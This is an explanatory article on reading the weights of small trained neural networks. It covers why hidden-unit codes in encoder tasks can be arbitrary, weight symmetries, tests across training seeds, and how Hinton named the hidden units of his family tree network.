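# Reading the weights of small trained neural networks: what hidden units can and cannot be said to mean

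## A small network, its weights and the two questions a reader asks of them

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Some units receive the input, some produce the output, and most networks also have hidden units in between. Each connection has a weight, a number by which it multiplies one unit's activity before passing the result to another unit. A designer chooses the number of units and how they connect, and training sets the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, but a small network may have a few dozen or a few hundred, few enough to print on a page. Since the 1980s, people have tried to work out from such printouts what a network has learned.

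### The network and its inputs

A small network receives one letter from A to H, in one of four colours, and must name the letter whatever its colour. It has eight input units for the letters and four for the colours. For a red C, the unit for C and the unit for red have the value 1 and the other ten have the value 0. Each group of units is a one-hot input, meaning that exactly one of its units is on. Each group is also called a category of input, so this network has two categories, letter and colour. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network that received facts about two family trees in the same way, through a one-hot group of 24 units for a person and another of 12 for a relationship.

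Behind the inputs sit three hidden units, and behind those eight output units, one per letter. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, divides the work of a unit into two steps. The unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds up the products, which gives the total input. Then it puts the total through a fixed function to get its own activity. For hidden unit j,

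h_j = f(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j)

where x_i is the activity of input unit i, w_ij is the weight from i to j, and b_j is a constant, the bias, that makes the unit easier or harder to turn on. A common choice for f is the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The outputs repeat the recipe with a second set of weights and biases:

y_k = g(Σ_j v_jk h_j + c_k)

That is the entire network. It has 36 weights into the hidden units, 24 out of them and 11 biases, 71 numbers in all.

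One-hot inputs make the first formula easy to read because all but two of the x_i are zero. The total input for a red C is just the weight from C, plus the weight from red, plus the bias. If those are 4, 0.2 and −1, the total is 3.2 and the activity is 0.96. A blue C, with a weight of −0.1 from blue, gives an activity of 0.95. A red D, with a weight of −5 from D, gives 0.003. A reader can tell from these weights that the unit is on for C and off for D, and that colour hardly affects it, but finding a word for what the unit stands for is a separate problem.

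Training begins with small random weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the designer wants. A procedure such as back-propagation computes how the error on those examples would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

This procedure does not specify what a hidden unit should mean. As Rumelhart and colleagues point out, the task fixes the inputs and outputs but not the hidden units. Training determines when each hidden unit is active, which "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Hinton goes further and writes that a hidden unit "can choose what it represents". Both are figures of speech. Training reduces the error, and as a by-product each hidden unit ends up on for some inputs and off for others. A person labelled the input and output units but not the hidden units, and whether suitable labels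 exist for them is an open question for each trained network.

### Local, distributed and binary representations

The usual vocabulary for hidden units comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation, such as the letter inputs above, gives every item its own unit. Hinton notes in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that local codes are easy to understand and to write by hand, and that designers often use them for a network's inputs.

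In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Hinton and colleagues also describe each unit as standing for a set of items, with the code picking out a single item as the overlap of the sets whose units are on. In their example of a hidden layer for written words, one unit might be on for every four-letter word with a certain beginning. The unit receives only the letters as input, so a simple test on them has to be enough to decide whether a word belongs to the set. "All the words that mean *nice*" fails because a word's spelling doesn't show whether it has that meaning.

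A binary code is a hidden representation in which every unit is close to fully on or fully off for every item. Sigmoid units can also settle anywhere in between, and Chan (1991), who examined the hidden layers of small trained networks, distinguishes binary internal codes from analog ones. Binary codes are easier to discuss because each unit splits the items into those that turn it on and those that leave it off. They can also be compact. Eight letters need eight units in a local representation but only three in a distributed binary code, because three on/off units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. But when all eight patterns are in use, each unit is on for exactly four of the letters, and most groups of four letters have no name that could serve as a label for the unit.

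ASCII, a code computers use to store text, gives each character a pattern of seven bits. *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004) calls it a standard example of a distributed representation, since any one bit is on for many different characters. *ASCII format for network interchange* (Cerf, 1969) prints the whole table, so we can ask the same questions about each bit that we would ask about a hidden unit.

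In ASCII, capital A is 1000001 and small a is 1100001. For every letter, the bit worth 32 is off in the capital and on in the small letter, and the other bits are the same. That bit has a meaning, upper or lower case, but only for letters. It is also on for the digits and most punctuation, which have no case.

The three lowest bits look like this for the first eight letters:

| Letter | Bit worth 4 | Bit worth 2 | Bit worth 1 |
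|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest bit is on for A, C, E, G and every second letter after that, so it encodes only whether a letter's place in the alphabet is odd or even. A, E, I, O and U happen to be the 1st, 5th, 9th, 15th and 21st letters, all odd, so the bit is on for every vowel. Someone who tested only the five vowels and B, D and T could mistake it for a vowel detector, because it is off for those three consonants. But it is also on for C, G, K and five other consonants.

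Together, the three bits identify each letter from A to H, with H being the letter that has all three bits off. They would therefore work as the hidden code of the eight-letter network. Yet two people could agree on every entry in the table and still find no sensible heading for the last column except "odd-numbered". ASCII follows the alphabet because, as Cerf sets out, the binary values fix the order in which characters sort. A network that only has to tell letters apart has no such reason to follow the alphabet, so its code may be arbitrary, one of many that would work equally well, with the random starting weights determining which one it learns.

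Spratling and Johnson argue that if a unit has a meaning whenever some label fits it, then coining a word for "letter in an odd place" would give the lowest bit a meaning without any change to the code. That seems right, and it shows that having a label that fits is too weak a standard. Case differs from oddness in that people use it. A program can capitalise text by switching off the bit worth 32 and leaving the others alone. A reasonable standard for a hidden unit is that its split follows a property that matters for the task, and that the name correctly predicts how the unit responds to items the reader has not yet looked at. "Vowel" fails the second condition because it wrongly predicts the response to C.

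### What a unit stands for, and what the network relies on

Someone reading the weights of a trained network may want to know what a particular hidden unit stands for, or which inputs the network relies on, for instance whether colour affects its output.

Researchers distinguish the two questions under various names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, distinguishes that field's analysis of a model's internal representations and mechanisms from input attribution, which identifies the inputs that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction, contrasting earlier work on what a specific neuron computes with its own aim of measuring how important each input is to a prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds component attribution,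 which scores how much a component, such as a single neuron, contributes to an output. A high score marks a neuron as important but doesn't show what it represents. These methods score one input or one output at a time, whereas someone reading weights is asking about the network in general, since the weights are the same for every input.

The eight-letter network shows that we can sometimes answer the question about inputs even when the question about units has no answer. If its three hidden units are always fully on or fully off and it never makes a mistake, the eight letters must use all eight possible patterns, one each. Changing a letter's colour can therefore never flip a hidden unit, because the flip would produce another letter's pattern and the network would name the wrong letter.

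This limits the weights. If a letter with weight p turns a hidden unit on, the unit's total input must stay above zero even with the colour that has the lowest weight. If a letter with weight q leaves the unit off, the total must stay below zero even with the colour that has the highest weight. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels the bias, so p − q must be larger than the range of the colour weights. The letter weights therefore have a wider range than the colour weights at every hidden unit.

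The letter weights spread wider than the colour weights regardless of which letter has which pattern. Exchanging the codes of B and G, or scrambling all eight, changes the splits and makes any names a reader had given the units wrong.

The proof works only because the network has so few hidden units. With a dozen, colour might activate a unit without affecting the output, because the output weights on that unit could be close to zero or other units could cancel its effect. Large weights from a category are then evidence that the network relies on it, but that evidence needs checking.

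A network can also rely on an input that is not predictive by itself. Hinton and colleagues consider the three-letter strings that begin with w or l, continue with i or e and end in g or f. Only *wig* and *leg* are words. By itself, w is no better a sign of a word than l, and i is no better than e. Yet no network can sort the words from the rest without the first two letters, because a string is a word only if it begins with *wi* or *le*. Correlating single letters with the right answer would miss this. A hidden unit that comes on only for the pair *wi* needs sizeable weights from both positions, and the printout shows those weights.

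### Why read weights, and why in small networks

The obvious alternative is to run the network, record the hidden activities and see what turns each unit on. In *From Weights to Concepts*, a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) call this activation-based interpretability and contrast it with weight-based interpretability. They object that activation-based findings depend on the chosen dataset and its biases. The imaginary vowel detector is a mistake of this kind, since it came from a poor choice of test letters.

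Weights stay fixed once training ends, and together with the formulas they determine the output for every possible input, including those nobody thought to try. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) analyses the weight matrices of small trained networks without examining activations. Safety is a more recent motive for reading weights. If weights were legible, an auditor could search a model for hidden capabilities without designing inputs or running it. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes this task as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

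The weights determine what the network would do with any input, but they don't show which inputs it receives. Suppose the training examples contained no green letters, so the green unit was always off. In the back-propagation rule of Rumelhart and colleagues, the error changes with a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit the weight comes from. The weights from the green unit would therefore stay at their random starting values, unless the designer also shrank every weight a little at each step. They would look like any other weights on the printout, so a reader who doesn't know about the missing green letters may mistake random values for something the network learned.

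Small networks are a good place to find out how much of this works. The eight-letter network has only 32 possible inputs, so anyone can check a claim about a hidden unit against all of them. They can also retrain the network from a new random start to see whether the claim still holds. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. It also thinks models with a few hundred adjustable numbers probably have to become easy to understand before anyone fully understands one with billions.

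Failure on this test is stronger evidence about a method than success is. If a method cannot be used to work out what the hidden units of a 71-number network stand for, the failure cannot be blamed on the network's size. Success may depend partly on simplifying features that larger networks lack, such as one-hot inputs that are already labelled.

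## Why a hidden code can be arbitrary, and how to tell

Without the colours, the eight-letter network would be doing the encoder task, a standard test problem since the 1980s. It would only have to turn on the output that matches its input. Researchers call such a network an 8-3-8 encoder because it has eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs.

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) introduced the task in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, at Sanjaya Addanki's suggestion. They chose it because the best solution is easy to recognise but hard to find. The units in a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of network, turn on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. In each of 250 runs, the 4-2-4 network found four different codes. The 8-3-8 network found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs and seven in the other four, which left two letters with the same code.

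### The argument for arbitrariness

The case for calling such a code arbitrary has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The task treats the eight letters as interchangeable.
2. Every way of giving the letters eight different binary codes therefore works equally well.
3. Chance decides which assignment a network ends up with, usually through the random starting weights.
4. So the split at a hidden unit tells a reader nothing about the letters.

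The eight letters are interchangeable in the training examples, which pair each letter with itself (A in and A out, B in and B out, and so on). Swapping B and G throughout changes only the order of the list. The same is true of any other swap, so nothing in the examples can favour putting B on the same side of a split as G rather than as F.

Any of the 8! = 40,320 assignments of codes to letters works, because we can construct weights for it as follows. Each letter has a weight of +10 to every hidden unit that its code turns on and −10 to every other hidden unit. With hidden biases of zero, the hidden activities are within 0.0001 of 1 or 0. If a letter's code turns on m hidden units, its output has weights of +20 from those units, −20 from the others and a bias of −20(m − ½). The total input to that output is then about +10 for its own letter and about −10 or lower for every other letter.

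The same symmetry explains the role of chance. Swapping the starting weights of B and G, at both the inputs and the outputs, swaps the two letters throughout training and in the final code, but changes nothing else. If the starting weights for every letter come from the same random distribution, the original and swapped starting weights are equally likely, and so are all 40,320 assignments. This assumes that training shows every letter equally often and in no special order.

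In a longer account of back-propagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain why the initial weights have to be random. If all the weights began equal, every hidden unit would receive the same error signal, so the units could never differ. Ackley and colleagues did start with all weights at zero, but their units turn on and off at random, which was enough to make them differ.

Many of the 40,320 assignments differ only in the order of the hidden units or in which state of a unit is called "on". Three units can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, and their "on" and "off" labels can be chosen in 2³ = 8 ways, so each code appears in 48 versions. Dividing 40,320 by 48 leaves 840 distinct codes. With four letters and two hidden units, there are 24 assignments and 8 versions of each code, which leaves 3 distinct codes. Four letters can be split evenly in only three ways (AB from CD, AC from BD, and AD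 from BC), and a two-unit code uses any two of these splits.

A named split can still turn up by chance. Among the letters A to H, B, C, D and G have curved strokes, while A, E, F and H have only straight lines. A hidden unit with this split would look like a curve detector, although the inputs carry no information about the shapes of letters. Eight letters have 35 even splits and each code uses three of them, so about one network in twelve would contain this split. If a reader would also accept "odd-numbered letters" and "first half of the alphabet" as names, 200 of the 840 codes, or nearly a quarter, would contain at least one named split.

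Failed runs can mislead a reader in a similar way. cybertronai's *8-3-8 encoder*, a recent reproduction of the 1985 experiment, also succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, although it needed restarts and a penalty that pushes each hidden unit towards being on half the time. In the four failures, two pairs of letters shared codes. The task contains no resemblances between letters, but someone reading those weights might conclude that the network had found one in each pair.

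### How often the code is binary

The count of 840 covers only binary codes, and back-propagation does not always produce one. In a solution to the 8-3-8 task that Rumelhart and colleagues print, half of the letters have a hidden unit at 0.5. The second hidden unit is on for four letters and off for the other four. Each of the other two units is on for three letters, off for three and halfway for two, so it has no clear split. They report that sigmoid units tend towards extremes and that training often finds fully on and fully off values, but that intermediate solutions are also common.

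Chan trained encoders of increasing size from different starting points and plotted their hidden activities. The 4-2-4 networks had roughly binary codes every time. Most 8-3-8 networks did too, but in a few the items lay on the edges of the cube of possible activities instead of at its corners. Almost none of the 16-4-16 networks had a binary code, although their error was just as low. Chan suggests this is because more hidden units give the items more room to spread out. On this evidence, it is safe to assume a binary code only for the smallest encoders.

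Chan also trained networks on six or eight items with only two hidden units, which have four binary patterns, too few to give each item its own. The items lay roughly on a circle in the plane of the two hidden activities. An output unit can only divide that plane with a straight line, so a line has to separate each item from all the others. This is possible for points on a circle but not for a point surrounded by others. When Chan added hidden layers before and after the two units, the items spread over the whole plane, because the later layer could rearrange them before the output.

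A circular code is no less arbitrary than a binary one. Eight letters can be arranged around a circle in 7!/2 = 2,520 different orders, treating rotations and reflections as the same order. Chance determines which letters become neighbours, even though their similar hidden activities make them look related.

Spare hidden units also complicate the claim that all codes work equally well. When Ackley and colleagues gave four items three hidden units, the machine first found four different codes, then always changed them until every pair differed in at least two units, presumably so that one unit turning on by accident could no longer change one item's code into another's. Only two sets of four patterns have this spacing, those with an even number of units on and those with an odd number. So the task favours these two sets, but within either set, any item can still have any pattern.

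### Structure that breaks the tie

Letters stop being interchangeable once the network has to do something for some of them but not others. Suppose the eight-letter encoder gets a ninth output that must turn on for the vowels A and E. Swapping A and B throughout the training set now changes the set.

The new vowel output restricts the code. If the hidden units are binary, the eight letters sit at the eight corners of a cube, and the output has to separate the corners for A and E from the other six with a plane. It can do so only if an edge joins the two corners, so the codes of A and E must differ in exactly one unit and agree in the other two. Of the 840 codes, 360 meet this condition. The task requires nothing else of the code, so which of the 360 the network learns is left to chance.

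Wiles (1993), in *Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks*, used a much richer structure, training encoders on several independent variables at once. Wiles points out that the items in a standard encoder are alternative values of one variable, so the network has no structure to exploit. The largest of Wiles's encoders had six hidden units and three variables with 14 values each, comparable to objects in 14 colours, 14 shapes and 14 sizes. Neighbouring values had similar outputs because they were represented by overlapping blocks of output units.

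After training, each variable had its own pair of hidden units. Units 2 and 4 carried the first variable, units 3 and 5 the second, and units 1 and 6 the third. Wiles analysed only one of these large networks in detail, so the result doesn't show how often training finds this arrangement. Which units carry which variable is arbitrary, but the division of the hidden layer by variable matches a division in the task. A reader could reasonably label a pair of units "colour". Labelling one unit of the pair "reddish" would be riskier because, as Wiles notes, such a code may offer no way to pick out, say, red and green as a group.

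Overlapping input patterns can also favour some hidden codes over others. Chan gave a 4-2-4 network inputs in which two of the four units were on. There are six such patterns, forming three pairs of exact opposites, such as 1100 and 0011. Any four of them produced the usual arrangement in the hidden layer. When Chan added a fifth, one pattern moved to the centre of the plane. With all six, the network failed to learn the task.

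In larger problems, the structure is often harder to see than a shared bit or an extra output. The family tree network is famous for hidden units that seem to vary with properties of the people that no input unit encodes.

### When one unit stands for one class

An arbitrary code spreads every item over several units, but training sometimes produces a hidden unit that responds to only one class of inputs. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) looked for the conditions under which this happens. Their networks sorted 500 patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were on in all its members, and the remaining bits were random. They counted a hidden unit as standing for a class if its activities for members of that class did not overlap with its activities for the other patterns.

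Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed this test. When Gale and colleagues randomly turned off some of the shared block's bits in each pattern, the number of such units fell, reaching zero at about 40%. High rates of dropout, a training method that switches off random hidden units, increased the number. The average network had 18 such units without dropout and 74 with 90% dropout, although 20% dropout made little difference. Replacing the distributed outputs with one-hot outputs removed nearly all of them. An encoder has one-hot outputs and only one pattern per class, so it is unlikely to contain units that can be named.

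*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for when units specialise in linear networks that reproduce their inputs, provided that hidden activity cannot be negative and that activity and weights are both penalised. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries one of them needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. The penalty grows with the square of the bias, so two separate units have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A single unit that adds the variables needs a bias of 2 if both can be −1 at once, which gives a penalty of 4. But if the data never contain that combination, and the lowest sum is −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, and its penalty of 1.44 is lower than that of two separate units.

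Whether a unit carries one variable can depend on a few extreme examples. In one test, removing a single data point turned a network whose units each carried one variable into one whose units mixed them. The same trends appeared in nonlinear networks, but in one image task the units separated the variables only with the constraints on activity and weights.

Whether individual units specialise also depends on the activation function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another over time, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. When they compared two unrelated tasks, 74% of softplus units, whose activity is always positive, specialised in one of the two, compared with only 30% of tanh units, whose activity runs from −1 to 1. Silencing the specialised units in a softplus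 network impaired one task and largely spared the other, but in a tanh network it impaired the other task too much for the effect to be selective. Yet certain weighted combinations of the tanh units did separate the two tasks. A task can therefore determine how a hidden layer divides its work without determining what any individual unit does.

There is also some renewed support for studying single units in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that newer methods extract. The old assumption that hidden units in trained networks never have meanings of their own was too strong. It holds for the encoder because of its symmetry, so a reader has to check for that symmetry in each new task.

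### Changes that leave every output the same

Two printouts can also differ because of a function-preserving change, which alters a network's weights but leaves its output the same for every input. The simplest such change is to reorder the hidden units, with each unit keeping its own weights.

Another change that leaves the network's output the same depends on the shape of the activation function. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) gives the example of tanh, which is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming weights flips the sign of its activity. Flipping the signs of its outgoing weights then cancels the effect. A sigmoid unit allows nearly the same change, because f(−z) = 1 − f(z), but each old outgoing weight must also be added to the bias of the output unit it feeds.

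With H tanh units there are H! orders and 2^H choices of which units to flip, so every network exists in H! × 2^H versions. For six hidden units, that makes 720 × 64 = 46,080 sets of weights that compute the same function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports proofs that, under certain conditions, reordering and flipping units are the only changes that preserve a tanh network's function. Those conditions have to exclude units whose outgoing weights are all zero, since the incoming weights of such a unit can take any value without affecting the output.

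The popular ReLU unit allows more. It passes on a positive total input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes how to rescale the unit by dividing its incoming weights, including the bias, by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Any positive number works, so a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent versions. Some networks have further equivalent versions that reordering and rescaling can't produce. In one example from the survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu, a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of zero outputs zero for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1.

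A reader should rely on quantities that survive these changes:

| Quantity | Reordering units | Flipping a tanh unit | Rescaling a ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's number in the list | changes | same | same |
| Sign of a weight into the unit | same | reverses | same |
| Size of a weight into the unit | same | same | changes |
| Ratio of two weights into the unit | same | same | same |
| Incoming weight times outgoing weight | same | same | same |
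| Unit's split of the items | same | same, with on and off exchanged | same |
| Sum of squares of all weights | same | same | changes |

The last row is why Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, could describe the many copies of a best set of weights as lying on one sphere.

Rescaling can reverse even a simple comparison between categories of input. Suppose the letter weights have a range of 4 at one ReLU unit and 1 at another, while the colour weights have ranges of 1 and 3. The ranges add up to 5 for letters and 4 for colours. If all the weights into the second unit are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the totals become 14 for letters and 31 for colours, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

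Function-preserving changes do not make a hidden code arbitrary. A unit that detects the letter C still does so after moving to another place in the list, and after a flip it is off for C and on for everything else. Either way, it splits the inputs into the same two groups. The 840 encoder codes have different splits, so no reordering or flipping turns one into another. Their outputs agree on the eight training inputs but could differ if B and C were turned on together, which never happens in training.

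Networks with very different weights can give the same outputs on the training inputs. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for networks with more hidden units than training inputs, in which one changes the weights into one hidden unit in any way and then adjusts the weights out of the others to compensate. With eight letters and nine hidden units, eight of the units can nearly always compensate for any change to the weights into the ninth, so the outputs for the eight letters stay the same.

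Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how arbitrary a hidden code can be in linear networks, whose hidden units pass on their total input unchanged. They chose weights so that the hidden activities of a set of items traced an elephant when plotted, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. They also found that using the smallest weights that solve a task limits this arbitrariness, because the training data then determine the hidden activities completely, apart from a rotation or reflection. A rotation preserves how similar any two items are but mixes the units together. Two such networks can therefore have the same similarities between items even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other, which is why researchers also compare whole patterns of activity.

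### Comparing networks trained from different seeds

The most direct way to find out whether a code is arbitrary is to train the network again with a new seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. The splits will differ from run to run if the starting weights determined the code, and will recur if the task did.

For an 8-3-8 encoder, we can train about ten networks that differ only in their seeds and set aside any that fail to learn the task. For each hidden unit, we split the letters into those for which its activity is above 0.5 and the rest. If a unit's activity is near 0.5 for some letters, it has no clear split, so we leave it out and note how many units this removes. We then write every split with the letter A's group first, so that a flipped unit gives the same split as the original. Finally, we count how many splits each pair of networks has in common, regardless of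 the order of the units.

Some matches will occur by chance. A binary code uses three of the 35 even splits, so each split in one network has a probability of 3/35 of appearing in an unrelated one. With three splits to match, two unrelated networks share 9/35 of a split on average, or about 0.26. The full distribution is more useful for judging a single pair:

| Splits in common | Share of unrelated pairs |
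|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| One | 20.4% |
| Two | 2.5% |
| All three | 0.1% |

One match between two networks is weak evidence. Ten networks make 45 pairs. If the codes are unrelated, those pairs should have about 11.6 matches in total, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A total above 20 would suggest that the task fixes part of the code, but the runs could also share something else, such as the order of the training examples or a letter that appears more often than the rest. The order should therefore vary with the seed as well.

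The chance level depends heavily on the size of the network. Two 4-2-4 encoders always share at least one split, because each uses two of the only three available. The well-spaced 4-3-4 codes of Ackley and colleagues use all three, so any two of those networks match perfectly even though the items are interchangeable. For networks of any size, a computer can estimate the chance level by shuffling the items' names in one network many times and counting its matches with the other after each shuffle.

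Matching whole splits can also miss structure. Adding the vowel output raises the average number of shared splits only from 0.26 to 0.32, a difference that ten networks would rarely reveal. A much better test is to count how often two particular letters fall on the same side. A and E share a side at exactly two of the three units in every binary code that solves the vowel task, but in only three out of seven arbitrary codes. If all ten networks showed this pattern, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 4,800 attempts. The test is this strong only if the reader chooses the pair beforehand. Eight letters form 28 pairs, so searching all of them makes a striking result about 28 times as likely to turn up by chance.

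## Naming hidden units from their weights

When a task favours some hidden codes over others, a reader can try to name individual hidden units from their weights. The best-known attempt is in Hinton (1986), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, which describes a network that answers questions about two families. The method has five steps:

1. Draw the weights into each hidden unit as a grid of squares, white for positive and black for negative, with larger squares for larger weights.
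2. Arrange the squares by known attributes of the inputs, so that inputs with an attribute in common sit together.
3. Propose a split that matches the pattern of black and white.
4. Check the split item by item, including the bias.
5. Check that the unit's outgoing weights make use of the split.

Suppose a hidden unit has the following weights (invented for this example) from eight members of the two families:

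| | Grandfather | Grandmother | Grandson | Granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Christopher 3.1 | Penelope 2.8 | Colin −2.9 | Charlotte −3.2 |
| Italian | Roberto 2.9 | Maria 3.0 | Alfonso −3.1 | Sophia −0.4 |

If the unit's bias is 0.8, the name "grandparent" is wrong for one person in eight, Sophia. Her total input is 0.4, so the unit's activity is 0.6, which puts her on the grandparents' side. A reader who looked only at the colours in a diagram would miss this, because the left half would be white and the right half black, making "grandparent" the obvious name.

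The fifth step matters because even a unit with a perfect split has almost no influence if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, argue that a unit's function depends on its outgoing connections as well as its incoming ones, so the incoming weights alone are not enough to deduce it.

### The family tree network

Hinton's two family trees, one English and one Italian, have 12 people each and the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart, such as Alfonso for Colin. The network receives a person and one of 12 relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) and must turn on the output for each person who has that relationship to the first. Given Colin and "aunt", it should turn on the outputs for Margaret and Jennifer.

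Hinton counts 104 facts of this kind. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, count 112 for the same trees because eight of the questions have two answers, which they count separately.

The 24 one-hot input units for people connect to six hidden units of their own, and the 12 for relationships connect to another six. Both groups of hidden units feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds another layer of six, which feeds 24 outputs, one per person. These connections have 576 weights, but someone naming the six hidden units for people can start with the 144 weights from the people inputs. Hinton deliberately left every clue about age, sex or nationality out of the inputs, so Colin's input is no more similar to Charlotte's than to Maria's.

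Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through those 100 facts 1,500 times. By the end, the right outputs were always above 0.8 and the others below 0.2. Hinton then tested the four remaining facts, counting an answer as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and every other output was below it. The network got all four right. After a second training run from different random weights, it got three.

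For the diagram, Hinton put the weights from the English people in a row and the weight from each Italian counterpart directly underneath. In this arrangement, a unit that distinguishes the nationalities has rows that differ, and a unit that ignores nationality has rows that match. Hinton named three of the six units:

- Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Most of the others ignored this difference.
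- Unit 2 encoded generation in three levels, with an intermediate activity for the middle generation.
- Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

Units 3, 4 and 5 have no names in the paper. None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which Hinton calls surprising at first. This is probably because each of the 12 relationship words already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is always a woman, whether the question is about Colin or Charlotte, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six hidden units for relationships served only to predict the sex of the answer. Hinton adds that a relationship such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the person's sex, because the sex of a spouse depends on whose spouse it is. Adding the word to the training facts would test this.

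### Why this task favours some splits

Unlike the letters in the encoder task, the 24 people in the family trees are far from interchangeable. If the relationships keep their meanings, the only way to exchange people and leave all 104 facts unchanged is to swap the whole English family with the whole Italian one. That swap reverses nationality but keeps everyone's generation and branch the same, so chance can decide whether a nationality unit is on for the English or for the Italians.

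The facts also make some splits more useful than others. The answer to every question has the same nationality as the person in it, so splitting by nationality removes 12 of the 24 candidates. Generation helps nearly as much. Husbands, wives, brothers and sisters belong to the same generation as the person; parents, uncles and aunts belong to the one above; and children, nephews and nieces belong to the one below. Once the network has the nationality, generation and sex of the answer, at most three candidates remain. The branch of the family can then separate, for example, the two English grandfathers, Christopher and Andrew.

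Hinton uses the term micro-inference for a rule that a unit in the central layer could apply to many facts at once. In the paper's example, a central unit comes on if the person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age. It then turns on a unit for "old" on the answer side. Someone following the outgoing weights of unit 2 should look for rules of this kind. Such rules would be hard to build with a random code, because no hidden unit would be on for just the old people.

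The test results are some evidence that the network had learned such rules. During training, the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer, only with other answers, so direct associations between people would have favored those other answers. Hinton also noticed that in every test case the network tended slightly to turn on the right person's counterpart in the other family, which fits a code that describes both families in the same terms.

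But four test facts are few, and Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from training. Their own method represents each person as a short list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's list into another's. It could generally complete all 112 facts even when 28 were left out of training. One of the three numbers in a person's list was "almost a feature for the nationality", so nationality appeared again under a very different method.

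Reruns of the original task gave less clear results. In cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, six of ten networks learned all their training facts, and the ten averaged 1.9 correct answers on four held-out facts. (cybertronai gives Hinton's score as two out of four, but the 1986 paper reports scores of four and three.) In the one network that cybertronai describes in detail, three of the six hidden units for people separate English from Italian, and two of those three also separate the branches of the family. Two other units follow generation, in opposite directions. In *Learning by back-propagating*, jerryy33 also found units for nationality and, less clearly, for generation, but could not interpret some of the other weights.

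The same attributes reappear, but not always in separate units. The task creates little need to separate them, because every central unit receives a weighted sum of all six hidden units for people and can recover nationality from several mixed ones. The cybertronai rerun also changed the activation function and the error measure and used no weight decay, so it's unclear which difference made its units less tidy than Hinton's. *family_trees* (2023), a teaching simulation of the same task, attributes Hinton's systematic codes to the small number of hidden units and the very long training.

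### Weight decay as an aid to reading

Hinton added weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret. After each of the 1,500 sweeps through the training facts, the program reduced every weight by 0.2%. A weight that has no effect on the error gets no correction from training, so it only shrinks, ending at 0.998^1500, or about 5%, of its starting size. Hinton's starting weights were between −0.3 and 0.3, so an unused weight would end up no larger than 0.015 in size and would be nearly invisible in the diagram. The weights from the unused green unit described earlier would fade the same way.

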